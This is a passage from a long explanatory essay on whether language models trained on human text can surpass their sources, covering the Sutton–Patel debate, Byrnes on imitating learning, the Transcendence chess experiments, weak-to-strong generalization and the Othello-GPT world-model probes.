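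Patel asked whether next-token prediction doesn't already involve predicting what comes next and learning from the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. This is correct for a model talking to a user but only partly correct for a model in training, because the next token in a case history or a results section often records what the world did in response. The model learns from that outcome even though someone else did the experiment.

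However, a model trained on human data cannot choose which experiments to run, and this is the strongest part of Silver and Sutton's case. Human games of Go contain very few positions that follow a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because people almost never play such moves, whereas a program that plays one itself gets data on what happens next.

Some discoveries need no new experiment. A theorem follows from axioms already in the textbooks, so a model trained on those textbooks might be able to prove it even if nobody has written down a proof. When Patel mentioned the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics differs from learning about the physical world because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions. The claim that human data cannot lead to new theorems fits poorly with this concession, and with the many open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026.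 But AlphaProof shows how much a system gains from being able to check its attempts.

#### Imitation as a starting point

Patel mainly objected that imitation and experience can work together. A model trained on human text can already answer some questions correctly when reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning needs such successes to build on. Patel compared this with human culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has pointed out that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. People copy their elders and then make small improvements. Sutton agreed with Henrich's account but regarded imitation as a thin layer on top of the trial-and-error learning that humans share with squirrels.

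Sutton acknowledged that nothing in principle prevents a system from starting with human knowledge and then learning from experience, but said that in practice researchers who started that way had always become attached to the human knowledge and lost to those who relied on computation. The obvious example is AlphaZero, which learned without human games and surpassed AlphaGo. It is weaker evidence about language, because an untrained system cannot learn language by playing millions of complete games against itself and checking who won.

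In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025), Patel tried to state Sutton's position at its strongest and then explained where they still differed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. Patel also compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilization to a dead end. Silver has since used the same comparison for the opposite purpose, calling human data a fossil fuel and self-taught systems a renewable one. Patel expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then to build successors that work as Sutton proposes.

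Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue their approach. Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (*Fortune*, 2026). Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is a joint venture with a former student, Khurram Javed. Silver and Sutton now both have a financial interest in the claim that text is not enough, though Sutton had worked on learning from experience for decades before founding Oak Lab.

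The two Oak Lab founders restated the case in 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton said that the internet is finite and the world is "massively bigger" than everything stored on it. He called artificial training data a big mistake, because a small program can only generate a small world. Sonya Huang, an interviewer, asked whether the loss could show which artificial data helped. Javed replied that engineers still have to decide what to generate. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, they would first have to find out what data it needs, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need engineers to do this. Huang also mentioned self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had repeatedly corrected the simulators after comparing them with real roads, and that the car should do this itself.

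In these examples, the limit comes from the data. Sutton's own design for an intelligent agent makes this clearer, because one of its four parts is a model of the world that learns by prediction. The agent acts, predicts the result, observes what happens and corrects the model. Reward plays only a small part in this. A network could minimize the same kind of loss as a language model while learning from the results of its own actions, and on Sutton's account it could keep discovering things that no person knew.

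### Imitation and innovation in children and models

Two years before Silver and Sutton's essay, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tried to test a similar distinction in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They describe language models as a cultural technology, like writing or the library, that passes on what people already know. Innovation, in their view, requires contact with the world. They proposed using the models as a test. If a system trained only on text can do something, then people could in principle learn to do it from others, without discovering it themselves.

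Their task involved household objects. To draw a circle without a compass, participants could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The ruler is a drawing tool like the compass, but only the teapot would work. To measure imitation, the researchers asked which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. They gave five models the same text as the human participants, at temperature 0, and presented the options in all six possible orders.

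| | Imitation: chose the associated object | Innovation: chose the object that works |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing would give 33%, so text-davinci-003, at 8.9%, strongly favored the wrong answer, as one would expect if it went by which words tend to appear together. GPT-4 did far better, though it clearly trailed the adults. Its 9-point gap to the children is less than twice the standard error implied by the reported figures, with only 42 children sampled. Yiu and her coauthors concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for tool innovation. But the difference between the models gives at least as much reason to think that better models would close the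 gap.

In a related experiment, children explored an unfamiliar machine until they worked out how it operated. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, the researchers then gave several language models a description of the evidence the children had produced, and the models struggled to draw the same conclusions. Since the models were given this evidence, they failed at inference, which is a different weakness from the lack of experience that Silver and Sutton describe.

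These results describe what models could do in 2023. If a later text-trained model reliably picks the teapot, then by the psychologists' own test, this kind of innovation can be learned from text. The systems that solved the open problems in 2026 innovated on a much larger scale, but their training went beyond predicting human text. Neither result would settle whether a model could discover a fact about the world that requires a new observation.

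### Copying a learning process

Sutton also complained to Sequoia Capital that the weights of language models "never change" once people are using them. Javed put the disagreement more narrowly, saying that developers may train on text as much as they like, but the model should keep learning afterwards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued more precisely in March 2026 that imitating a learner does not give a model the learner's ability to learn.

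Byrnes has a demanding idea of learning in mind. A deep Q-network, a type of program that DeepMind trained in 2013 to play Atari video games, starts with random weights and no examples of good play. For each screen $s$ and move $a$, it estimates the points that will follow, $Q(s,a)$. After making the move, it sees the points it gained, $r$, and the next screen, $s'$, and computes its error:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

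The expression $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ is the program's estimate for the best move on the new screen, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later points count a little less. The program changes its weights to reduce the error and repeats this millions of times. The weights end up encoding information about the game that nobody supplied. Byrnes thinks the human brain learns in a broadly similar way over a lifetime, and that adding facts to a memory is no substitute, since no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of an expert with 20 years in the field.

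Suppose that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is trained on a record of a deep Q-network learning the Atari game Breakout. The record covers every move over a million steps, from random play to skilled play, and the transformer is trained to predict the next one. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play by choosing the most likely next move. To keep improving as the deep Q-network did, the transformer would have to work out the effect of the deep Q-network's weight changes using only its own activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. Byrnes doubts that any transformer could do this. A transformer might play like the deep Q-network at a stage covered in its training data without being able to reproduce the learning that leads from one stage to the next.

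The doubt is about imitation in practice, not in principle. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favors the shorter ones. Given enough data, it would find the deep Q-network's learning rule and run it, and so predict the later improvement. But it needs unlimited computing power. Training a transformer finds only the transformer weights that best fit the data. If no set of weights can carry out a million steps of another network's learning, more examples won't help. Byrnes adds that searching directly for learning rules takes so much computation that even ambitious projects have explored spaces of only about 100 bits, far less than it takes to write out a learning algorithm.

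Byrnes applies this to people by imagining a man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because text by people with both levels of knowledge exists. But it cannot imitate how Joe learns well enough to show what he would produce after years of building a field that does not yet exist.

A larger example draws on a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written of a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If real geniuses were sealed off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual environment to live in, they would emerge with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes asks whether language models with fixed weights could do the same. By the end, each model would have to rely on a giant textbook in its context (the text it can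 read at once), describing a science unlike anything in its training. Byrnes is sure that the model could not understand, criticize and extend that science. If the test lasted only a minute, future models might well keep up with the geniuses.

Many readers objected that models do learn from their context. One cited the conjecture that this in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which evidence shifts belief between competing hypotheses. Byrnes replied that such inference can only be as good as the hypotheses available to it, and that in these cases the true hypothesis is far outside a transformer's range. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight changes, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues suggested in 2022, but he and the objectors disagree about whether it can imitate millions.

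The closest experiment to the Breakout example is algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues described in 2022. They trained a transformer on the learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents and reported that it got better at new tasks by trial and error, with its weights fixed. Byrnes was reluctant to take the result at face value. The tasks were also small, such as finding a hidden goal in a room, where a system can improve a lot just by remembering where it has already looked. The experiment is evidence against the claim that imitation can never copy learning, but it provides little evidence about whether imitation could copy a century of science.

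Other readers suggested that the learning could happen outside the network. A model with a database can record new facts and look them up later, and one reader imagined a database containing a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. A comment under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes the same point about Sutton's criticism, that the system as a whole can learn continually even if its language model does not. Byrnes answers that the model would still have to understand what it looked up, which is the same difficulty as with the giant textbook. His answer is more convincing for a wholly new science than for a new job, where most of what a person learns builds on familiar ideas.

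Some methods write new knowledge into a model's weights. Doc-to-LoRA, released by Sakana AI in February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document into a small set of additional weights for a language model, without a separate training run. Javed said the company behind the programming tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model from the behavior of many users at once. Updating a model from one user's experience is harder, because training on a single new example can damage what the network already knows, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this problem can be solved if each weight learns at its own rate and the network keeps receiving new random units, but Javed said this would require training a new model from scratch.

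One reader suggested a loop in which a model works something out in its context and developers then train it on the result, so that the next round starts from a higher level. Byrnes did not rule this out, but said the learning would then come from the program that gathers the data and runs the training, not from imitation. This reply defends the original claim by narrowing it to models whose weights stay frozen. Developers can choose to unfreeze the weights, and each round of the loop could still consist of next-token prediction.

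Byrnes warned readers not to infer that language models are stupid or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. A frozen model may know more than any person when its training ends, and may solve problems that no person has solved, as long as the solution does not depend on years of further learning. Developers also regularly replace their models with versions trained on newer text, so discoveries made by people and earlier models can enter the new weights.

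## How a model can outperform every author it was trained on

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that imitation has a ceiling under certain conditions. A model that perfectly imitates equally weighted sources, sampled at temperature 1, never scores higher on a task than the best of them. A source is a person or simulated expert whose output the model learns from, and the paper uses "transcendence" for a trained model scoring higher than its best source. The proof is correct, but real models don't have to meet its conditions.

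### Why a perfect imitator earns the average

Suppose $k$ sources answer questions. Source $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$, and each answer earns a reward $r(x,y)$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A random draw decides which source answers each training question. The model with the lowest loss then matches the mixture of all the sources:

$$\bar f(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x).$$

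Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that $f$ earns on the test questions. Because this average is linear in the probabilities, the mixture earns the average of what the sources earn:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

If three sources are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. That meets Cunningham's weak grade, which compares a model with the average person, but not the strong grade, which compares it with the best person.

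Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any function, so poor learning does not explain the ceiling. The ceiling depends on the model sampling at temperature 1, every source being equally likely to have answered any given question, and the test containing only questions of the kind the sources answered. If any of these conditions fails, a model can exceed the ceiling.

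### Lowering the temperature

Suppose a model's only source answers a multiple-choice question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A model that imitates this source perfectly is also right 40% of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, it is almost always right because it nearly always chooses the most likely answer, which is the correct one.

Now suppose the source is still right 40% of the time but makes one particular mistake 50% of the time and another 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature to near 0 makes a model trained on this source worse, because it then almost always makes the more common mistake.

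| Temperature | Right, if errors split 20/20/20 | Right, if errors split 50/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 10% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best source at every temperature below some threshold if and only if it beats that source by always choosing the most likely answer. Low temperature works like a majority vote among the sources. The theorem doesn't establish whether the majority is right, which depends on the subject and the sources.

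The vote always succeeds in two situations. In the first, a single source knows the best answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. Its most common answer is still the best one, so no other sources are needed. In the second, each source is an expert in one field and guesses at random in the rest. With ten equal fields and four options per question, each expert gets 32.5% of all questions right. When the ten experts' answers are mixed equally, the correct answer to any question has a probability of 32.5% and each wrong answer has 22.5%. A model near temperature 0 almost always picks the most probable answer, so it gets everything right.

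A model trained on a mix of sources can give the right answer even when each source's most frequent answer is wrong. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a shorter article also called *Transcendence*, illustrate this with two sources that usually err in opposite directions. Suppose two chess players each find the best move 45% of the time and otherwise blunder. Each player always makes the same blunder, but the two blunders differ. A model imitating either player alone would always blunder at low temperature. A model imitating both would play the best move 45% of the time and each blunder 27.5% of the time, so at low temperature it would always play the best move.

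This weakens the argument that a model must reproduce its authors' mistakes. At low temperature, a model stops repeating a misconception that 30% of people hold if 60% know better. But it repeats a misconception that most people hold even more consistently than they do, so a model trained in Silver's flat-Earth world would be more uniformly wrong than the people in it.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games drawn from about a billion that humans played on Lichess between January and October 2023. One model, ChessFormer 1000, was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000. Two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. Each game was a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. They were not given the rules, the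 board position or the players' ratings.

Each model's rating came from 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At temperature 1, neither exceeded its cap, as the proof predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap even at low temperature.

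Zhang and Malach took their inspiration from an earlier program that had shown the same effect. Maia 1, a chess network trained to imitate players rated 1100 to 1200, consistently plays at about 1500.

The gain came mostly from a few positions. The team took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The lower temperature raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, compared with 23% at temperature 1. This pattern makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that others would have avoided.

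To explain why ChessFormer 1500 failed, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players disagree. They sampled a million games from each data set and computed the entropy of players' moves in each position that occurred more than 100 times. On their scale, 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between players rated 1500 and 2000.

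The entropy figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. They come from three data sets and leave out most of the middle of the game, where positions almost never repeat. They also measure only how much players disagree, which doesn't show whether the most popular move is a good one. All three models ended up near 1500, which could also happen if a network of this size that isn't given the board position can't get much better than that, whatever games it is trained on. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help decide between the two explanations.

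The rarity of repeated positions also calls into question the theory's assumption that every source has an answer to every question. After about move 15, the model faces positions that no large group of players has ever faced. It can only estimate what they would have played by generalizing from similar positions, so the majority vote is partly the model's own construction. Zhang and colleagues found signs that the model does generalize this way, since its internal activity groups positions by which side is winning.

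The team also gave several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, questions about passages from Wikipedia. Lower temperatures improved the answers. This supports the denoising mechanism, but it doesn't demonstrate transcendence in language, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have done.

Zhang and colleagues warn readers who worry about superintelligence that their results are not evidence of "novel abstract reasoning, but just denoising of errors". ChessFormer 1000 avoids blunders that many of the players it was trained on also avoid, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it plays good moves none of them would have considered.

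### Knowing whom to imitate

Natalie Abreu and several members of the same group then looked for forms of transcendence that don't depend on scattered errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms, of which only the first depends on such errors. In skill denoising, sources make different mistakes and the model takes the majority answer. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the people who know about it would. In skill generalization, it combines facts from different sources to answer a question that none of them could.

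Abreu and colleagues built an imaginary world so that they could control which facts each source had. They took the structure of part of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and used a language model to generate new names for everything in it. The result was a knowledge graph, a network of about 25,000 entities joined by 54,500 facts such as who governs a place or where someone died. Each simulated expert received its own copy, in which some facts were made false by replacing the name of one entity with that of another of the same type. Each expert then produced paragraphs in which every sentence stated a fact from its own copy. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and tested how many of the true facts it could complete. Because the names were fictional, GPT-2 could not have learned the facts beforehand.

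In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of them correctly at temperature 0. The correct name can be the most common answer even when only 20% of the experts know it, because the other 80% give many different wrong names. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

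The model reaches Cunningham's strong grade here, since it is about four times as accurate as any single expert. It doesn't reach the super-strong grade, which compares it with the best expert on each question. The chance that none of 100 independent experts knows a given fact is $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion, so someone who always asked the right expert would score almost 100%.

The average of several numerical estimates can be more accurate than any one of them. If the true answer is 10 and three people guess 8, 9 and 13, their average is exactly right. Cunningham is therefore a little too strict in holding that reducing noise cannot reach the super-strong grade. But a model at low temperature gives the most likely answer, not the average, so a user who wants the average has to sample many answers and compute it.

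#### Selection at temperature 1

Denoising fails when people who know little about a subject share the same misconceptions. Selection can still work, because people tend to write about what they know. Cunningham calls this specialization. A model trained to predict the usual answer to a question about insects will sound like an entomologist, since entomologists wrote much of the text where such questions come up.

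This removes the equal weights from the proof, so the ceiling at temperature 1 no longer holds. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of medical ones, while a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 would score $0.8\times 90\%+0.2\times 30\%=78\%$. If both wrote equally about everything, it would score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text in the other's field, it would score 42%, lower than either of them.

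Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two sources $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the reward that source $a$ earns on question $x$ on average, and $g_a(x)$ the probability that $a$ was the one who answered it in the training data. The model beats $a$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_b(x)\,(r_b(x)-r_a(x))\big]>0,$$

and it beats $b$ if the same holds with the letters exchanged. Adding the two gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0.$$

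In words, each source must tend to write more than the other where it is the better of the two. This condition is necessary for the model to beat both sources, but not sufficient. Suppose the doctor also gets 80% of legal questions right, which brings the doctor's overall score to 85%, and each source still writes 60% of the text in its own field. The condition holds, yet the model scores only 76%, because the lawyer's bad medical advice lowers its score more than the lawyer's slight advantage in law raises it.

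In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 clusters of facts as possible areas of expertise. Each expert knew just 1% or 10% of all facts. An expert with accuracy $s$ in a cluster wrote down a fact from it with probability

$$\alpha s+(1-\alpha).$$

At $\alpha=1$, experts never mention anything they are always wrong about. At $\alpha=0.8$, the lowest value tested, they are five times as likely to mention a fact from a cluster they know perfectly as one from a cluster they know nothing about. Accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the graph.

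These experts are more restrained than most people who write on the internet. Cunningham points out that the most talkative people are sometimes the least accurate on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, and that the same mechanism would make a model worse than the average person on those topics. He also notes that models answer questions about astrology as an astrologer would. In the general case of his mathematical model, two people write down their beliefs about everything. He conjectures that a computer trained on both will average their beliefs, and so do worse than each person on the questions that person knows.

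A model that selects perfectly gives the same answer as whoever is best on each question. Cunningham's grades require an error no larger than the human one, so the model technically earns the super-strong grade by tying. It could replace a panel of all the experts, but it would add nothing to the panel's knowledge.

### Answering what no source could answer

To go further, a model has to answer questions whose answers no author in its training data knew. Cunningham calls this interpolation and gives an example in which answers depend on the sum of several unknown factors. To illustrate, suppose Ann and Ben both know that a fence lasts 12 years with paint and a stone base. Ann also knows that it lasts 8 years without the paint, and Ben knows that it lasts 6 years without the stone base. Neither knows how long it would last without both. If the two effects add up, a model that learned from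 Ann and Ben can compute the answer as $8+6-12=2$ years.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that join two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. Each expert now knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes. Each test question combined facts from two experts' clusters, so no single expert could answer it. For this harder task, the team trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also trained it on up to 80,000 two-fact statements, each within a single expert's knowledge, which taught it the form of the question.

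The model learned nearly all the single facts but often failed to combine them. With all 80,000 examples, it answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut that always names the most common entity of the right type. Accuracy increased steadily with the number of examples. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37%, but rewording the two-fact statements made no difference. Preliminary tests suggested that a bigger model would not help much.

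Accuracy rose above 60% when the researchers trained the model to name the connecting entity before the final answer. Asked about the award, it would first write the screenwriter's name and then the prize. Abreu and colleagues observe that this turns generalization back into selection. Once the model has written the screenwriter's name, some expert can answer the remaining question. A model may therefore exceed its sources much more easily when it writes out intermediate steps than when it has to combine facts internally while predicting one token.

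Abreu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why a model would combine facts. Memorizing two-fact statements takes one table entry per statement, while deriving them from single facts takes one entry per single fact, plus some fixed overhead for looking things up twice. A learner biased toward smaller solutions will therefore switch to deriving the statements once the training data contain enough of them. By this reasoning, 80,000 statements should have been plenty for a graph with 54,500 single facts, unless the overhead is very large. Yet the real model got most of the test questions wrong, so training a transformer evidently does not lead to the smallest solution as reliably as this reasoning requires.

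The model passes the super-strong grade on these questions, though by a small margin, because its sources could only guess. But a person who had read both experts' paragraphs could also have answered every question. Exceeding what each author knew is much easier than exceeding what any human could work out from the same library. Exceeding each author may still matter a great deal in practice, since nobody can read the whole library. Cunningham's examples include translating between two languages that no one person speaks, though in 2023 he knew of no explicit test of this. The taxonomy also leaves out skill discovery, Abreu and colleagues' term for abilities that do not come from combining what the sources already knew.

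### Different assumptions and tacit knowledge

Cunningham describes two more mechanisms that might produce something new. One depends on priors, the assumptions a learner brings to the data. In his mathematical model, if a person writes down everything they have observed, and a computer with the same priors learns from that record, the two will agree on every question, including those the person gets wrong. (If the person writes down only part of it, the computer does worse on everything else.) A computer with better priors can find patterns in the same record that the person missed.

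His example is a model trained on centuries of astronomical observations that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. As with the new disease, the result depends on the prompt. The model should give the astronomers' answer if asked where Venus will be on June 16, but it might use the true cycle to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

If this mechanism works, it reaches the super-strong grade. Cunningham found no clear case of a language model outperforming people for this reason. The nearest evidence he cites is research going back to the 1950s in which simple regression formulas beat experts at learning to predict from unfamiliar data, including clinical judgments based on a few cues. Those formulas were fitted to data on outcomes, which text only sometimes contains.

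The other mechanism draws on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words. For example, a model that has learned to predict how persuasive people will find a paragraph can search for the one they would rate highest. A paragraph with just 20 features that can each take two forms has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible versions, which is too many for a writer to judge but not for a computer to score.

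Cunningham cites work by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been trying to satisfy the raters' criteria. This mechanism also seems able to reach the super-strong grade, since its output could be better than anything a person has written. But the improvement comes from search or reinforcement learning, and next-token prediction can supply only the knowledge of what people like.

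### Students that outperform their teachers

In 2023, an OpenAI team directly tested whether a model trained to copy a weaker source ends up at the source's level. The team had small models label examples and then trained GPT-4 on the labels (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). The small models stood in for people, because the team wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

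"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, then the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for trusting its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers and over 40% when the two models were close in size. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the student recovered about 10%.

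The student models almost always outperformed their teachers, but they had learned little from them. Burns and colleagues explain that GPT-4 already had good representations of most of these tasks from its original training, so the weak labels only had to bring them out. The experiment is therefore evidence about elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The result meets none of Cunningham's grades, because the people who wrote GPT-4's training text were also sources, and nobody compared the student with them.

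The students also copied some of their teachers' errors, and more of them as training went on. Burns and colleagues warned that later models might copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's, because those models will have been trained extensively to predict what people say.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the conditions that earlier theories relied on to explain how a student can improve on its teacher: the student has a larger capacity than the teacher, training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily or in a different way, or training stops before the student has absorbed all the teacher's mistakes.

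There is also a limit to the improvement. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied simple two-layer networks in which training changes only the top layer. A large student that learned only from a small teacher's labels could beat the teacher, provided that training stopped early. But they proved that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's:

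$$\text{student error}\ \ge\ \tfrac{3}{4}\,(\text{teacher error})^2,$$

where an error of 1 means having learned nothing. A good teacher with an error of 0.1 might have a student with an error as low as 0.0075. A poor one with an error of 0.9 cannot have a student below 0.61. A chain of students, each teaching the next, does not get around the limit. Medvedev and colleagues show that it holds for a broad class of learning rules, even if the student starts with more informative features than the teacher.

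The theorem does not cover a student that begins as a good predictor and only needs fine-tuning, which is roughly GPT-4's position in the OpenAI experiment. A base model learning from human text does not begin as a good predictor. If the theorem applied to such models, which nobody has shown, imitation could improve greatly on good sources but could not turn nearly random ones into a reliable model. Abreu's experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, don't contradict this, because their errors canceled out across 100 independent sources and the theorem concerns a single fixed teacher.

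Later experiments show that the improvement can be fragile. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the simple method often leaves the student worse than its teachers when the test examples differ in kind from the training examples. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that confident but wrong labels are especially harmful in that situation.

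Better methods can recover far more of the gap under favorable conditions. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week of work with small open models. A group of Claude agents then reached 97% after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production.

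## Whether lower loss requires a model of the world behind the text

In March 2023, Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token." In his view, text has statistical patterns because something in the world produces them, and a network can compress those patterns only by capturing what produces them. For text written by people, this includes the writers' thoughts, feelings and ideas. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes a conversation from the same month in which he told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that a network trained to predict the next word accurately learns "a world model".

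Sutskever then argued that such a network might surpass the human level. A user could ask it what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but the network could extrapolate from ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree."

This reasoning depends on several claims that can hold or fail separately:

1. The world shapes text, so text carries information about the world.
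2. A compact model of the world predicts text better than surface patterns do.
3. Training finds that model.

The conclusion also requires the model to keep working where the text runs out, since no such person wrote any of it.

Few people dispute that the world shapes text, as in Yudkowsky's examples of results sections and hash lists. To test whether lower loss requires a model of that world, researchers mostly use small artificial worlds, where they know the true rules and can check whether a network represents those rules and uses them to predict.

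### A board inside a game predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs trapped in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

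Memorization could not explain this. A model trained without any games that opened on square C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02% on unseen sequences.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the state of the board from Othello-GPT's activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained network. To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, they altered its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite color. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A list of patterns from past games would be little help there,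 because no past game contained such a board.

These probes had two layers, so they could do some computing of their own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activations, which leaves much less room for this, but Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong.

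Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The earlier probes were trained to detect black and white discs, but the network encoded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on this distinction reached 99.6% accuracy. The researchers could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed vector to the activations, after which the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors.

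Later work confirmed the result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which checks probing results against stricter baselines, reports 99% accuracy for the linear probe. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board state with up to 99% accuracy.

Othello-GPT seems to have shortcuts as well as a world model. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Even in these late positions, though, altering the board representation changed the network's predictions.

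Many squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so it is not obvious why training would lead a model to represent the full board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this to two indirect effects of training. Later predictions use earlier computations, so training also improves those computations to help predict later moves. The same weights process every position in the sequence, so a circuit that helps at one move also runs at others. The direct pressure to predict the next move works against representing the full board, because it favors using the same representation for boards that allow the same moves.

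### Facts that no document states

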